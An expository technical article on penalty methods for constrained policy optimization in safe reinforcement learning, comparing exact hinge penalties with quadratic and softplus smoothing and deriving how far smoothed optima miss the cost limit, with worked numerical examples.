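# Smoothing nonsmooth safety penalties in policy optimization: constraint violation and gradient stability

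## Constrained policy training and the hinge penalty

Safe reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured harm below a limit. A common way to enforce the limit is to add a penalty that worsens the training objective whenever the harm exceeds it. A hinge penalty, which is zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line, can hold the system exactly at the limit. But gradient-based training handles the corner at the limit badly. Many methods therefore round off the corner, which introduces an error in where training ends up.

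### The constrained problem

A policy π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, and is now usually a neural network with parameters θ. Running the policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, with a reward and a cost at each step. The expected return J_R(π) is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over trajectories. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, typically 0.99. The expected cumulative cost J_C(π) is the same average with costs in place of rewards.

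A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an environment of this kind together with a cost limit d. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d. In a navigation task that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used for their experiments, a simulated robot earns reward for approaching a target and incurs a cost of 1 when it hits a hazard, with a limit of 25. The limit applies to the average, so a policy that satisfies it can still have single runs that go well over. (A stricter kind of constraint caps the cost at every step. The cumulative kind is the subject here.)

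Optimisation texts minimise by convention, so write f(θ) = −J_R(π_θ) and g(θ) = J_C(π_θ) − d. The problem becomes

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0.

The constraint value g is positive when the policy violates the limit and negative when it leaves some of the allowance unused.

### The multiplier as a price

The classical method adds the constraint function g(θ), weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0, to the objective f(θ). The resulting function, f(θ) + λ·g(θ), is the Lagrangian. The multiplier's value at the constrained optimum, λ*, is the rate at which the best achievable objective improves as the limit loosens.

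Suppose a delivery robot has one adjustable parameter, its speed θ. Its return is 6θ − θ², its cost is θ, and the cost limit is 1. Without the limit, the best speed would be 3, for a return of 9. The limit reduces the best speed to 1 and the return to 5. Raising the limit to 1.1 raises the return to 5.39, a gain of 0.39 for 0.1 of extra cost. As the change in the limit shrinks, the ratio of gain to extra cost tends to 4, so λ* = 4. If the limit were replaced by a penalty of 4 per unit of cost, speed 1 would still be best, since it minimizes −6θ + θ² + 4(θ − 1).

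If the limit were 5, the robot would still settle at speed 3. Loosening the limit would not improve the objective, so λ* would be zero. At the optimum, either g = 0 or λ* = 0, so λ*·g = 0. This condition is called complementary slackness.

λ* is unknown before training. Primal-dual methods learn it during training, raising λ while the policy violates the limit and lowering it while the policy stays below the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe the usual problem with this approach. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it lags behind the policy, and training swings between unsafe and overcautious behaviour. A penalty with a fixed weight has no multiplier to learn.

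### Why a finite weight is enough

The hinge penalty is κ·max(0, g(θ)), where κ is the penalty weight. It is zero while the constraint holds and rises linearly with g(θ) once the constraint fails. Training then minimises f(θ) + κ·max(0, g(θ)) with no constraint.

In the robot example, a weight of 5 puts the minimum exactly at the correct speed, 1. The objective falls as speed rises to 1, and above 1 its slope is 2θ − 1, which is positive. A weight of 500 gives the same minimum. A weight of 3 is too small and moves the minimum to speed 1.5, where the cost is 50% above the limit. The minimum stays at speed 1 as long as the weight is at least λ* = 4.

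Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, traces exact penalties of this type to work by Eremin and Zangwill, and puts their success down to slope. Just outside the feasible set the hinge already rises at a nonzero rate, so a finite weight can outpace whatever f gains by crossing. Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over to policy training in an algorithm they call P3O, and their proof is short. Let θ* solve the constrained problem and let κ ≥ λ*. Then for every θ:

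- f(θ) + κ·max(0, g(θ)) ≥ f(θ) + λ*·max(0, g(θ)), since κ ≥ λ*
- ≥ f(θ) + λ*·g(θ), since max(0, g) is never below g
- ≥ f(θ*) + λ*·g(θ*), since θ* minimises the Lagrangian
- = f(θ*), by complementary slackness
- = f(θ*) + κ·max(0, g(θ*)), since θ* is feasible.

No θ does better than θ*. With several constraints the same argument works for any κ at least as large as the largest multiplier.

The P3O paper also claims in its theorem that the two problems have the same set of solutions for κ ≥ λ*, but this can fail when κ = λ*. For example, if f = −4θ and g = θ − 1, then λ* = 4, and with κ = 4 the penalised objective equals −4 for every θ ≥ 1, so unsafe choices tie with the safe solution θ = 1. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove their general version under the strict condition κ > λ*, which rules out ties by making the first inequality in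 the chain strict at every infeasible point. The linear example is relevant to CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, because their return and cost are both linear in the frequencies with which the policy visits each state-action pair. The distinction matters little in practice, since anyone choosing κ without knowing λ* will aim well above it.

The third line has a more serious gap. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that θ* satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. These conditions make θ* a stationary point of the Lagrangian, which is also a global minimum if the problem is convex. Milosevic and colleagues assume convexity and at least one strictly feasible point. But a policy network makes the problem nonconvex in θ, so the step may fail. Suppose f = −θ² for θ between 0 and 2, with the limit at θ = 1. The Lagrange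 multiplier at the limit is 2, but with κ = 2.5 the penalised objective is −1 at the limit and −1.5 at θ = 2, so its minimum is well over the limit. In this example, κ must exceed 3 for the minimum to be at the limit.

There are partial repairs. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a strong-duality result for cumulative constraints, under which the dual problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, as the third line requires. But that result covers optimisation over all policies, and a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), by much the same group, assumes that an optimal policy and multiplier exist for the dual problem.

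Abbasov's approach does not require convexity, but its guarantee is only local. If g is smooth and its gradient stays away from zero near the boundary, then above some finite penalty weight, a local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised one, and nearby local minima of the penalised problem solve the constrained one locally. With one constraint, suppose ‖∇f‖ ≤ L and ‖∇g‖ ≥ c just outside the limit. If the weight κ exceeds L/c, the two gradients cannot cancel, so the penalised objective has no stationary points on the unsafe side close to the limit. For neural policies, this local guarantee is about the most one can claim.

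### P3O, the unsmoothed reference method

P3O builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy π_k, takes several gradient steps on that batch, and discourages large changes along the way. PPO relies on advantages. The reward advantage A_R(s, a) is how much more return action a brings in state s than π_k brings there on average, and the cost advantage A_C is the same quantity for cost. Write r(θ) for the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. P3O minimises

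L_R(θ) + κ·max(0, L_C(θ)),

where

L_R(θ) = average of −min{ r·A_R, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_R },

L_C(θ) = average of max{ r·A_C, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_C } + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

The last term of L_C is the measured constraint value of the old policy, and the term before it estimates how the update will change that value. The factor 1−γ comes from the identity that links advantages to differences in return. Before clipping, this factor scales f and g equally, so it does not change λ*.

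The clip function keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, with ε = 0.2 in the experiments. Together with the min and the max, it makes both estimates pessimistic. Once an update has reduced the probability of a costly action to 0.8 of its old value, reducing it further does not lower the estimated cost on that batch, while an increase above the old value counts in full.

Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set κ. In one, the algorithm multiplies κ by a constant above 1 after every gradient step until it reaches a cap, and the update ends early if the new policy differs too much from the old one. In the other, the algorithm rescales the advantages to roughly zero mean and unit variance and keeps κ fixed. In their experiments with κ fixed at 20, P3O ended near the cost limit with more reward than three rival methods. This κ weighs rescaled quantities, so it is not directly comparable with a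 λ* measured in return per unit of cost. For their later off-policy variant, Zhang and colleagues fixed κ at 5 and said that the largest multiplier was intractable to estimate.

Why not make κ enormous and be done with it? Part of the answer is P3O's second theorem. The exactness proof concerns states as the *new* policy would visit them, but the batch holds states that the *old* policy visited. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and let m be the number of constraints. Using the old states then shifts the penalised objective by at most

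(1 + κm)·γ·A_max·√(2D)/(1−γ),

where A_max is the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, over states. In short, the worst-case error is O(κm√D). It grows in proportion to κ, so a weight far above the threshold buys nothing in exactness and makes the surrogate objective less trustworthy. As a number the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, one constraint, κ = 20 and a divergence of 0.01, the paper's cap, it comes to about 294 times A_max. Its use is in showing which way the error moves.

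### What the kink does to training

The gradient of the penalised objective is ∇f + w·∇g, where w is the weight on the cost gradient. With a hinge, w jumps from 0 to κ when the estimated constraint value changes from negative to positive. At the start of each P3O update, the ratio r is 1 and the advantages average out to about zero, so w depends almost entirely on the sign of the measured J_C(π_k) − d. With a limit of 25, for example, w is 0 if the estimated cost is 24.9 and κ if it is 25.1.

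At a constrained optimum on the limit, ∇f = −λ*·∇g, so the total gradient ∇f + w·∇g vanishes only if w = λ*. With the hinge, w is 0 on the safe side and κ on the unsafe side, so it never equals λ* when κ is above the threshold. The gradient is therefore −λ*·∇g on the safe side, which pushes the policy over the limit, and (κ − λ*)·∇g on the unsafe side, which pushes it back. The minimum is in the right place, but the slopes on either side do not shrink as training approaches it.

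In the robot example with κ = 20, the slope jumps from −4 to +16 at the limit. Starting from speed 1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 visits speeds of 1.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.88, 1.09 and 0.28, and never settles. Each time the speed crosses the limit, the next step reduces it by about 0.8, and it takes several steps to climb back. A smaller step size shrinks these swings but also slows all other learning. A larger κ makes each drop bigger, which is a problem because not knowing λ* is a reason to choose a large κ. P3O's clipping and early stopping limit the size of each update, but they don't remove the jump in w.

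In real training, the constraint value is also an estimate from a finite batch, so sampling noise alone can flip w between 0 and κ when the policy is near the limit. According to *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), penalty methods ordinarily need separate estimates of the constraint's value and gradient, and with a hinge, an error in the value matters only if it changes the value's sign.

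Zhang and colleagues correctly remark that the P3O loss is differentiable almost everywhere, and an optimiser will hardly ever land exactly on the corner. This is less reassuring when the limit reduces the return the policy can achieve, because the solution then sits at the corner. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, object that the hinge gives inaccurate gradient information at the boundary, and replace it with a smooth function. "Inaccurate" is perhaps the wrong word, since the gradient is correct on each side of the boundary, but the gradient doesn't show how near the limit is.

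With a smooth penalty, the weight on the cost gradient rises continuously through the region around the limit. At some constraint value the weight equals λ*, so the total gradient vanishes and training can converge. That constraint value is not guaranteed to be zero.

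## Why a smooth penalty loses exactness, and by how much

A standard technique finds the constraint value at which training settles under a smooth penalty without solving the whole training problem. It solves for a single number, the distance between the policy's expected cost and the limit.

### Reducing the problem to one variable

Let p(u) be the minimum of f(θ) over all θ with g(θ) ≤ u, which is the best objective available when the limit loosens by u. The original problem has the value p(0), and a negative u means a tighter limit. In policy training, −p(u) is the highest return a policy can achieve with an expected cost of at most d + u, so the graph of p shows the trade-off between return and cost. Let λ(u) = −p′(u) be the rate at which the best objective improves as the limit loosens, with λ(0) = λ*.

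Now take a penalty κφ(g), where φ is a function that never decreases. Then

minimum over θ of f(θ) + κφ(g(θ)) = minimum over u of p(u) + κφ(u).

Any θ with constraint value u = g(θ) has f(θ) no lower than p(u), so the left side is at least as large as the right. Conversely, for any u, the θ that attains p(u) has a constraint value of at most u. Its penalty is therefore at most κφ(u), so the left side is no larger than the right. *Convex Optimization Models* (2019), a textbook chapter, proves this identity for penalties that are zero wherever the constraint holds. The argument here needs only that φ never decreases, so it also covers functions such as the softplus, which is positive even where the constraint holds.

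The right-hand problem has one variable. If φ and p are smooth, setting the derivative to zero gives

κφ′(u) = λ(u).

The left side is the increase in the penalty from one more unit of cost, and the right side is the gain in the objective from that unit. The textbook chapter covers only whether u = 0 is a solution. When it is not, elementary calculus gives u, and the distances from the limit below are calculated this way unless a source is named.

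If f and g are convex, then p is convex too, so λ(u) never rises as u grows, and each further loosening of the limit gains no more than the one before. If φ is convex, the slope κφ′(u) never falls as u grows. The optimum is where λ(u) and κφ′(u) cross. If λ(u) is positive there, the loosened limit binds, so the trained policy has a constraint value of exactly u.

### A worked example

Consider minimising ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. Without the limit the best x would be 2, so the limit binds and the solution is x = 1. The constraint value is g(x) = x − 1. If the limit loosens by u, for u up to 1, the best choice is x = 1 + u. Therefore

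p(u) = ½(1 − u)² and λ(u) = 1 − u,

which gives λ* = 1. Apart from a shift of x by 2, this is the problem on which Ito and Takeuchi (2012), in *Nonsmooth method for constrained optimization*, compared two algorithms for smoothed penalties.

With the hinge, the function to minimise is ½(1 − u)² + κ·max(0, u). Its slope at the limit, u = 0, is −1 on the safe side and κ − 1 on the unsafe side. Any κ of at least λ* = 1 therefore puts the minimum at x = 1, as in the robot example.

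The simplest smooth alternative is the quadratic penalty (ρ/2)·max(0, g)², where ρ is its weight. Its slope on the unsafe side is ρu. With ρ = 5 the optimality equation is

5u = 1 − u,

so u = 1/6 and x = 7/6. The objective at that point is about 0.347, against 0.5 at the correct solution. The penalised optimum gets its better objective by breaking the limit, since the first small amount of violation adds almost nothing to a squared penalty.

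Ito and Takeuchi's formula gives a check on this figure. They round the hinge with a parabola over a width ε and continue it as a straight line beyond that. In this problem, with penalty weight β, their minimiser exceeds the limit by ε/(ε + β). Within the rounded part, their penalty has the same slope as a quadratic penalty with ρ = β/ε. With β = 2 and ε = 0.4, ρ is 5 and the violation is 1/6.

### How far a quadratic penalty misses

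For the quadratic penalty, the general optimality equation is ρu = λ(u), or u = λ(u)/ρ. In a convex problem λ(u) is at most λ* on the unsafe side. The violation is therefore at most λ*/ρ, and close to that value when ρ is large. A better estimate includes the curvature of the trade-off, p″(0):

u ≈ λ*/(ρ + p″(0)).

In the worked example p″(0) = 1 and p is exactly quadratic, so the estimate is exact.

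| Weight ρ | Violation u | Estimate λ*/ρ | Product ρu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1667 | 0.2 | 0.833 |
| 50 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.980 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Ten times the weight leaves roughly a tenth of the violation, and no finite weight removes it. The delivery robot does worse at the same weight because its λ* is 4. Its p″(0) is 2, so with ρ = 5 its violation is 4/(5 + 2), about 0.57, and it drives at speed 1.57, where a hinge with a weight of 5 held it at exactly 1. (The two weights have different units, since one multiplies a squared cost, so they are comparable only through the results.)

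Polyak (2016), in *The Legendre Transform in Modern Optimization*, traces this kind of penalty to a 1943 method by Courant for equality constraints c(x) = 0, where the penalty is (k/2)·c(x)². At the penalised minimum, the gradient of f plus k·c times the gradient of c is zero. The product k·c therefore acts as a Lagrange multiplier, and the remaining violation is that product divided by k. Polyak shows that the product tends to a true multiplier as k grows, which gives the same λ*/k rule. He adds that a method whose convergence depends on an unbounded weight can hardly be expected to reach high accuracy. Abbasov raises the same objection to squared violations, and also notes that a growing weight makes the penalised problem increasingly ill-conditioned.

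The last column of the table holds the products ρu, which approach λ* = 1 from below. This is a general feature of the quadratic penalty and follows from the dual problem. The dual function q(λ) is the minimum of the Lagrangian over x for a fixed multiplier λ, and λ* maximises it. In the worked example, q(λ) = λ − ½λ², with its maximum at λ = 1. Polyak proves that minimising with Courant's penalty is equivalent to maximising q(λ) − λ²/(2k). The extra term is a Tikhonov regulariser, which pulls the multiplier towards zero. With a weight of k = 5, the function to maximise is λ − ½λ² − λ²/10, and the maximum moves from 1 to 5/6. The multiplier on cost is then a sixth too small, so the optimum incurs too much cost.

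In *Convex Optimization Models*, the corresponding term for the hinge is zero for multipliers between 0 and κ and infinite above κ. So the hinge caps the multiplier at κ and has no other effect on it. If κ is above λ*, the cap doesn't change the solution.

### Telling the side from the slope at the limit

It is possible to tell whether a smooth penalty will leave the optimum feasible without solving the equation. At u = 0, the slope of p(u) + κφ(u) is κφ′(0) − λ*. If this is negative, going over the limit still lowers the total, so the optimum violates the constraint. If it is positive, the total falls as the policy moves back from the limit, and the optimum leaves some of the allowance unused. For a convex problem, then, the optimum is feasible exactly when

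κφ′(0) ≥ λ*.

The quantity on the left is the boundary slope. It is zero for a quadratic penalty and for the Moreau envelope of the hinge, whatever the weight, so the optimum under either penalty violates every limit for which λ* is positive. The softplus has a positive boundary slope, so the weight determines which side of the limit the optimum falls on. The slope of the log barrier grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side, which keeps the optimum feasible.

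The test gives the side but not the distance. For that, suppose the smoothing has a width δ, and that changing δ only rescales the shape of the bend: φ(u) = δ·φ₁(u/δ), where φ₁ is the version with width 1. Then φ′(u) = φ₁′(u/δ). When the smoothing is light, λ(u) stays close to λ*, and the optimum is near

u ≈ δ·s, where s solves φ₁′(s) = λ*/κ.

Halving the width halves the optimum's distance from the limit but doesn't change which side it falls on, which depends only on how λ*/κ compares with φ₁′(0). If a trained policy is slightly over the limit, sharpening the penalty will reduce the violation but not eliminate it. In a convex problem, the true optimum is at least as close to the limit as this estimate, because the true λ(u) is no larger than λ* on the unsafe side and no smaller on the safe side.

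A smooth penalty can also reduce return when the best unconstrained policy is already below the limit. A quadratic penalty is flat there, so it does not change the policy. A penalty that still rises on the feasible side has κφ′(u) > 0 at that policy, while λ is zero, so the equation's solution has slightly lower cost and return.

Ito and Takeuchi prove that the error from their rounded hinge vanishes with its width, ε. Their function never differs from the hinge by more than ε/2, so with one constraint and a penalty weight of κ, the penalised objective changes by at most κε/2. As ε tends to zero, any limit point of the smoothed solutions solves the hinge problem. If κ is also large enough for the hinge to be exact, and the solutions are unique, the smoothed solutions converge to the constrained solution. They suggest a width of about 10⁻⁶, which is reasonable for their deterministic solver,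 since it exploits the structure of the problem, but not necessarily for a policy trained by gradient steps on noisy estimates of its cost.

### One weight against a range of weights

Under the slope condition, the optimum falls exactly on the limit only if κφ′(0) = λ*. No value of κ satisfies this when φ′(0) is zero and the limit binds. When φ′(0) is positive, one value does, but it is of little use in practice because finding it requires knowing λ*.

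The hinge penalty can be exact because it has no single slope at the limit. Its subdifferential there, the set of slopes of lines that touch the graph at that point without rising above it, is the interval from 0 to κ. The condition for an optimum at the limit is that λ* lies in this interval, which holds whenever κ ≥ λ*. Smoothing reduces the interval to a single slope.

*Convex Optimization Models* gives the general theorem and credits it to 1975 work by Bertsekas. The theorem covers convex problems whose dual has the same finite optimal value, with a convex penalty that is zero wherever the constraints hold and positive elsewhere. The penalised and constrained problems then have equal optimal values if and only if some optimal multiplier belongs to the subdifferential of the penalty at zero. Because this condition is both necessary and sufficient, it rules out the quadratic penalty as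 well as admitting the hinge. The theorem requires a strict inequality to exclude the ties that can occur at κ = λ*.

The shape of the penalty away from the limit matters much less. Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, studied penalties of the form κQ(v), where v is the size of the violation. They require Q to be zero at v = 0, to be positive for v > 0, and to have a positive, finite starting slope. Q = v (the hinge) and Q = v + v² (a hinge that steepens) both qualify, but Q = v² does not, because its starting slope is zero. With a single constraint, the threshold for κ is λ* divided by the starting slope, so a penalty that starts at a tenth of the hinge's slope needs ten times the weight. The required weight goes to infinity as the starting slope approaches zero, its value for the quadratic penalty.

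With several constraints, the threshold also depends on how the violations are combined. Han and Mangasarian's threshold is a norm of the multiplier vector, dual to the norm that measures the violation. If the penalty adds up the violations, the threshold is the largest multiplier. If it penalises only the worst violation, the threshold is the sum of the multipliers, which can be much higher when a policy has many cost limits.

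Han and Mangasarian mention linear programs as an exception to the rule that quadratic penalties need an infinite weight, but this exception does not guarantee a feasible minimum. When minimising −x subject to x ≤ 0, for example, the quadratic penalty puts the minimum at x = 1/ρ, which is infeasible for every finite ρ. A single minimisation does recover the multiplier exactly, since ρx = 1 = λ*. When p is a straight line near the limit, λ(u) does not change with u, so the estimate λ*/ρ of the violation has no error. CMDPs with finitely many states and actions are linear programs of this kind.

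In such problems, a smooth penalty can be exact over a range of weights if the cost limit falls exactly on a corner of the trade-off curve. The curve consists of straight pieces, and at a corner between two of them the value of loosening the limit drops, say from 3 just below the corner to 1 just above it. Any penalty slope between 1 and 3 at the limit then puts the optimum on the limit. An exact solution over a range of weights therefore needs a corner in either the penalty or the trade-off curve. A designer can put a corner in the penalty, but a limit chosen for other reasons would fall on a corner of the trade-off curve only by luck.

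Burke (1991) points out in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* that several researchers have constructed exact penalties that are differentiable. These typically use the gradients of f and g to build a running estimate of the multiplier, whereas the argument above that smooth penalties lose exactness concerns penalties that depend on the constraint value alone. Penalties that use these gradients are harder to apply in policy training, because both gradients are themselves noisy estimates.

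### What remains without convexity

The identity between the two minimisation problems still holds for policy networks because its proof does not require convexity, but p may not be convex. The equation κφ′(u) = λ(u) can then have several solutions, some of which may be local minima or even maxima.

The rule that holds in θ itself is weaker. At any stationary point of the smoothed objective,

∇f(θ) + κφ′(g(θ))·∇g(θ) = 0.

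These are the first-order conditions for minimising f when the limit is shifted by u = g(θ), with κφ′(u) as the multiplier. So any point where gradient training converges is a stationary point of a constrained problem with a slightly wrong limit. The multiplier is specific to that point and need not equal the slope of the global trade-off curve p.

The nonconvex example from the discussion of exact weights shows that the outcome can depend on where gradient descent starts. In that example, f = −θ² for θ between 0 and 2, and the limit is θ = 1, so λ(u) = 2(1 + u) rises with u. Suppose the penalty is a hinge with κ = 2.5, rounded by a parabola over a width of 0.1. On the unsafe side, the optimality equation has two solutions, a local minimum at θ ≈ 1.087, just over the limit, and a local maximum at θ = 1.25. The global minimum is still at θ = 2, as with the unrounded hinge, and the equation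 does not hold there. Gradient descent that starts below 1.25 ends near the limit if its steps are small, but if it starts above 1.25 it ends at θ = 2, the largest possible violation.

Even when the solution near the limit is the right one, λ*/ρ can underestimate its violation. In the same example, a quadratic penalty with ρ = 5 puts the minimum at u = 2/3, while λ*/ρ is only 0.4. In convex problems λ*/ρ is an upper bound on the violation, but here the violation exceeds it because each further unit of cost gains more than the last. With ρ = 20 the violation is 0.111 and the estimate is 0.1, so the estimate improves as the weight grows. Bertsekas (1976), in *On Penalty and Multiplier Methods for Constrained Minimization*, proved convergence and convergence rates on nonconvex problems for a class of methods that includes the quadratic penalty.

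The hinge can also lose exactness. Burke shows that a finite weight makes it exact at a local solution if and only if the problem is calm there, meaning that loosening the limit by a small amount u improves the nearby objective by at most a constant times u. That constant is then a sufficient weight. Calmness fails, for example, when minimizing f = −θ subject to g = θ² ≤ 0. Only θ = 0 is feasible, and loosening the limit to u lowers the best objective value to p(u) = −√u, which falls infinitely steeply at u = 0. With a hinge of weight κ, the minimum is at θ = 1/(2κ), where the violation is 1/(4κ²), so the hinge misses the limit at every finite weight, as a smooth penalty would.

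A cost limit of zero resembles this example. If costs are never negative, g is never negative, so max(0, g) equals g. The penalty then has no corner in θ, and the gradient of g is zero at any feasible θ where g is differentiable. Whether a finite weight is exact depends on how steeply the return rises with the first small amount of cost. Burke cites results showing that, within a range of limits where the problem stays feasible, calmness fails only at exceptional limits, so a limit slightly above zero will usually restore calmness.

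## Softplus smoothing

The softplus replaces the corner of the hinge with a curve of adjustable width. For a smoothing width δ > 0 it is

φ_δ(g) = δ·log(1 + exp(g/δ)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Well below the limit the exponential is tiny and the function is close to zero. Well above the limit it is close to g. Its derivative is the sigmoid

σ(g/δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−g/δ)),

which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at g = 0. With a penalty weight of κ, the weight on the cost gradient is then κσ(g/δ). For κ = 3 and δ = 0.1 this weight is 0.81 just inside the limit at g = −0.1, 1.5 at the limit and 2.19 at g = 0.1, where the hinge would jump from 0 to 3.

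The softplus exceeds the hinge by δ·log(1 + exp(−|g|/δ)). This gap is largest at the limit, where it is δ·log 2, or about 0.69δ. At a distance of 3δ on either side, it is below 0.05δ.

### The softplus as a smoothed maximum

The formula comes from Nesterov's general method for smoothing functions defined as maxima. The hinge is the largest value of r·g over all r between 0 and 1. The best r is 1 when g is positive and 0 when g is negative. At g = 0 every r gives the same value, which creates the corner. Nesterov's method adds a small strictly concave term in r, so the best r is always unique and changes continuously with g.

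Li, Grigas and Atamtürk (2022), in *New Penalized Stochastic Gradient Methods for Linearly Constrained Strongly Convex Optimization*, point out that the softplus results when the added term is δ times the entropy H(r) = −r·log r − (1 − r)·log(1 − r):

φ_δ(g) = maximum over r in [0, 1] of r·g + δH(r).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = σ(g/δ), so the optimal r equals the slope of the softplus at g. The entropy lies between 0 and log 2, so the softplus exceeds max(0, g) by at most δ log 2.

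The entropy also has a meaning in the dual problem. Polyak analyses the softplus under the name log-sigmoid method and shows that minimising with it is equivalent to a regularised dual problem. In the notation used here, that problem is to maximise

q(λ) + κδ·H(λ/κ) over 0 ≤ λ ≤ κ.

The entropy term is largest at λ = κ/2, so the smoothing pulls the multiplier towards half the penalty weight, whereas the quadratic penalty pulls it towards zero. If λ* is below κ/2, the pull makes the multiplier too large and the optimum is below the limit. If λ* is above κ/2, the multiplier is too small and the optimum exceeds the limit.

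### Where the optimum lands

The optimality equation κφ′(u) = λ(u) becomes κσ(u/δ) = λ(u). With λ* in place of λ(u), the approximation for light smoothing, solving for u gives

u ≈ δ·log(λ*/(κ − λ*)).

For κ between λ* and 2λ*, the logarithm is positive and the optimum violates the constraint. At κ = 2λ*, the optimum is exactly on the limit, regardless of the smoothing width. For κ above 2λ*, the logarithm is negative and the optimum is below the limit.

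In the running example, minimising ½(x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, λ(u) = 1 − u and λ* = 1. With δ = 0.1, solving the full equation numerically gives these positions:

| Weight κ | Estimate of u | Actual u |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| 1.5 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.069 | −0.060 |
| 5 | −0.139 | −0.124 |
| 20 | −0.294 | −0.269 |

The estimate has the right sign throughout and overstates the distance, as it must in a convex problem. It is poor at κ = 1.1 because the sigmoid has to be near its upper end, where it is almost flat, so the estimate depends heavily on the exact value of λ(u). The multipliers behave as expected from the dual problem, with implied values of 0.946 at κ = 1.5 and 1.060 at κ = 3.

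With the softplus, a high weight κ makes the policy safer but lowers its return. At κ = 20 the objective is 0.805, compared with 0.5 at the constrained solution. The loss in return grows slowly with κ, because for large κ the unused allowance is about δ·log(κ/λ*). A weight ten times λ* leaves roughly 2.2δ unused, and a weight a hundred times λ* leaves 4.6δ. If the cost limit is 25 and δ is 1, those policies would have expected costs of about 22.8 and 20.4. Someone who does not know λ* can therefore guess high and choose δ small enough that leaving a few multiples of it unused is acceptable.

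Setting κ too low is much worse than setting it too high. The implied multiplier cannot exceed κ, so if κ is below λ*, the optimum moves past the limit until λ(u) has fallen to about κ. With κ = 0.5 in the running example, the violation is about 0.5 at δ = 0.1 and remains 0.5 as δ tends to zero. Polyak notes that the method with κ = 1 does not in general converge to the solution, however sharp the softplus becomes. He therefore increases κ as the width δ shrinks, setting κ = δ^(−α) with α between 0 and ½. κ eventually exceeds any λ*, and the unused allowance still vanishes because δ shrinks faster than log κ grows.

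### Several cost limits

With several constraints and one weight, each constraint value settles near its own position,

u_i ≈ δ·log(λ_i*/(κ − λ_i*)),

and this is zero only if κ = 2λ_i*. Two limits with different multipliers need different weights, so a single κ can't put both on their limits.

Suppose a robot has a collision limit with a multiplier of 4 and an energy limit with a multiplier of 1. With κ = 8, the collision cost is at its limit and the energy cost is about 1.9δ below its limit. With κ = 5, the collision cost is 1.4δ over its limit and the energy cost is 1.4δ under. κ = 2 would work for the energy limit alone, but it is below the exactness threshold for collisions, so the collision violation no longer shrinks with δ. To satisfy every limit when δ is small, κ has to exceed twice the largest multiplier, which leaves the costs with the smallest multipliers furthest below their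 limits. Separate weights of 2λ_i* would put every cost at its limit, which separate widths would not do, but they require an estimate of every multiplier.

### Proven bounds

The position formula is an approximation for small δ, but Li, Grigas and Atamtürk (2023), in *On the Softplus Penalty for Constrained Convex Optimization*, prove bounds that hold at a given width. They assume that the objective and the m constraint functions are convex, that the constraint gradients change at a bounded rate, and that some point satisfies every constraint strictly. They also assume that ‖∇g_i‖² ≤ C₀ + C₁·|g_i| for some constants C₀ and C₁, which limits how fast the gradients grow. Linear and quadratic constraints meet this condition.

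Their first bound concerns the objective. Write θ_δ for the minimiser of the smoothed problem and λ_max for the largest multiplier, choosing the smallest such value if the optimal multipliers are not unique. For κ > λ_max,

−κ·(total violation) ≤ f(θ_δ) − f(θ*) ≤ mκδ·log 2.

The penalty is never negative, so f(θ_δ) is at most the smoothed objective at θ_δ. Since θ_δ minimises the smoothed objective, this value is at most the smoothed objective at θ*, where each of the m penalties is at most κδ·log 2. This gives the upper bound, f(θ_δ) ≤ f(θ*) + mκδ·log 2. The lower bound follows from the exactness of the hinge. In the running example with κ = 3 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the loss is 0.208 and the actual loss is 0.062. The bound grows in proportion to κ, while the loss grows much more slowly, so the bound is a poor guide to the loss when κ is large.

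The second bound is on the sum of the violations, or their 1-norm. For any point θ and any κ > λ_max, (κ − λ_max) times this sum is at most mκδ·log 2 plus the amount by which the smoothed objective at θ exceeds its value at θ*. At the exact minimiser that excess is zero or negative, so

total violation ≤ mδ·log 2 · κ/(κ − λ_max).

In the running example with κ = 1.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.208 and the actual violation is 0.054. Unlike the position formula, the bound also covers training that stops early. If κ ≥ 2λ_max and the smoothed objective at θ is within mκδ·log 2 of its minimum, the total violation is at most 4mδ·log 2. The bound does not show which side of the constraint boundary the minimiser is on. With one constraint and κ ≥ 2λ*, the exact minimiser has no violation, but at κ = 2λ* the bound is still 2δ·log 2.

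Their third bound is on the 2-norm of the violations, the square root of the sum of their squares. It needs a strongly convex objective, one that curves upward at a rate of at least s > 0 in every direction. For κ ≥ λ_max and a small enough δ,

2-norm of the violations ≤ √m·δ·log(Uκ/(sδ)),

where U = 2C₁·max|g_i(θ*)| + 2mC₀. "Small enough" means δ ≤ (Uκ/s)·e⁻² and 2mC₁δ·log(Uκ/(sδ)) ≤ U. The proof follows the solution as δ grows from zero and bounds the speed at which the constraint values move. It therefore limits their movement in both directions, including any increase in unused allowance.

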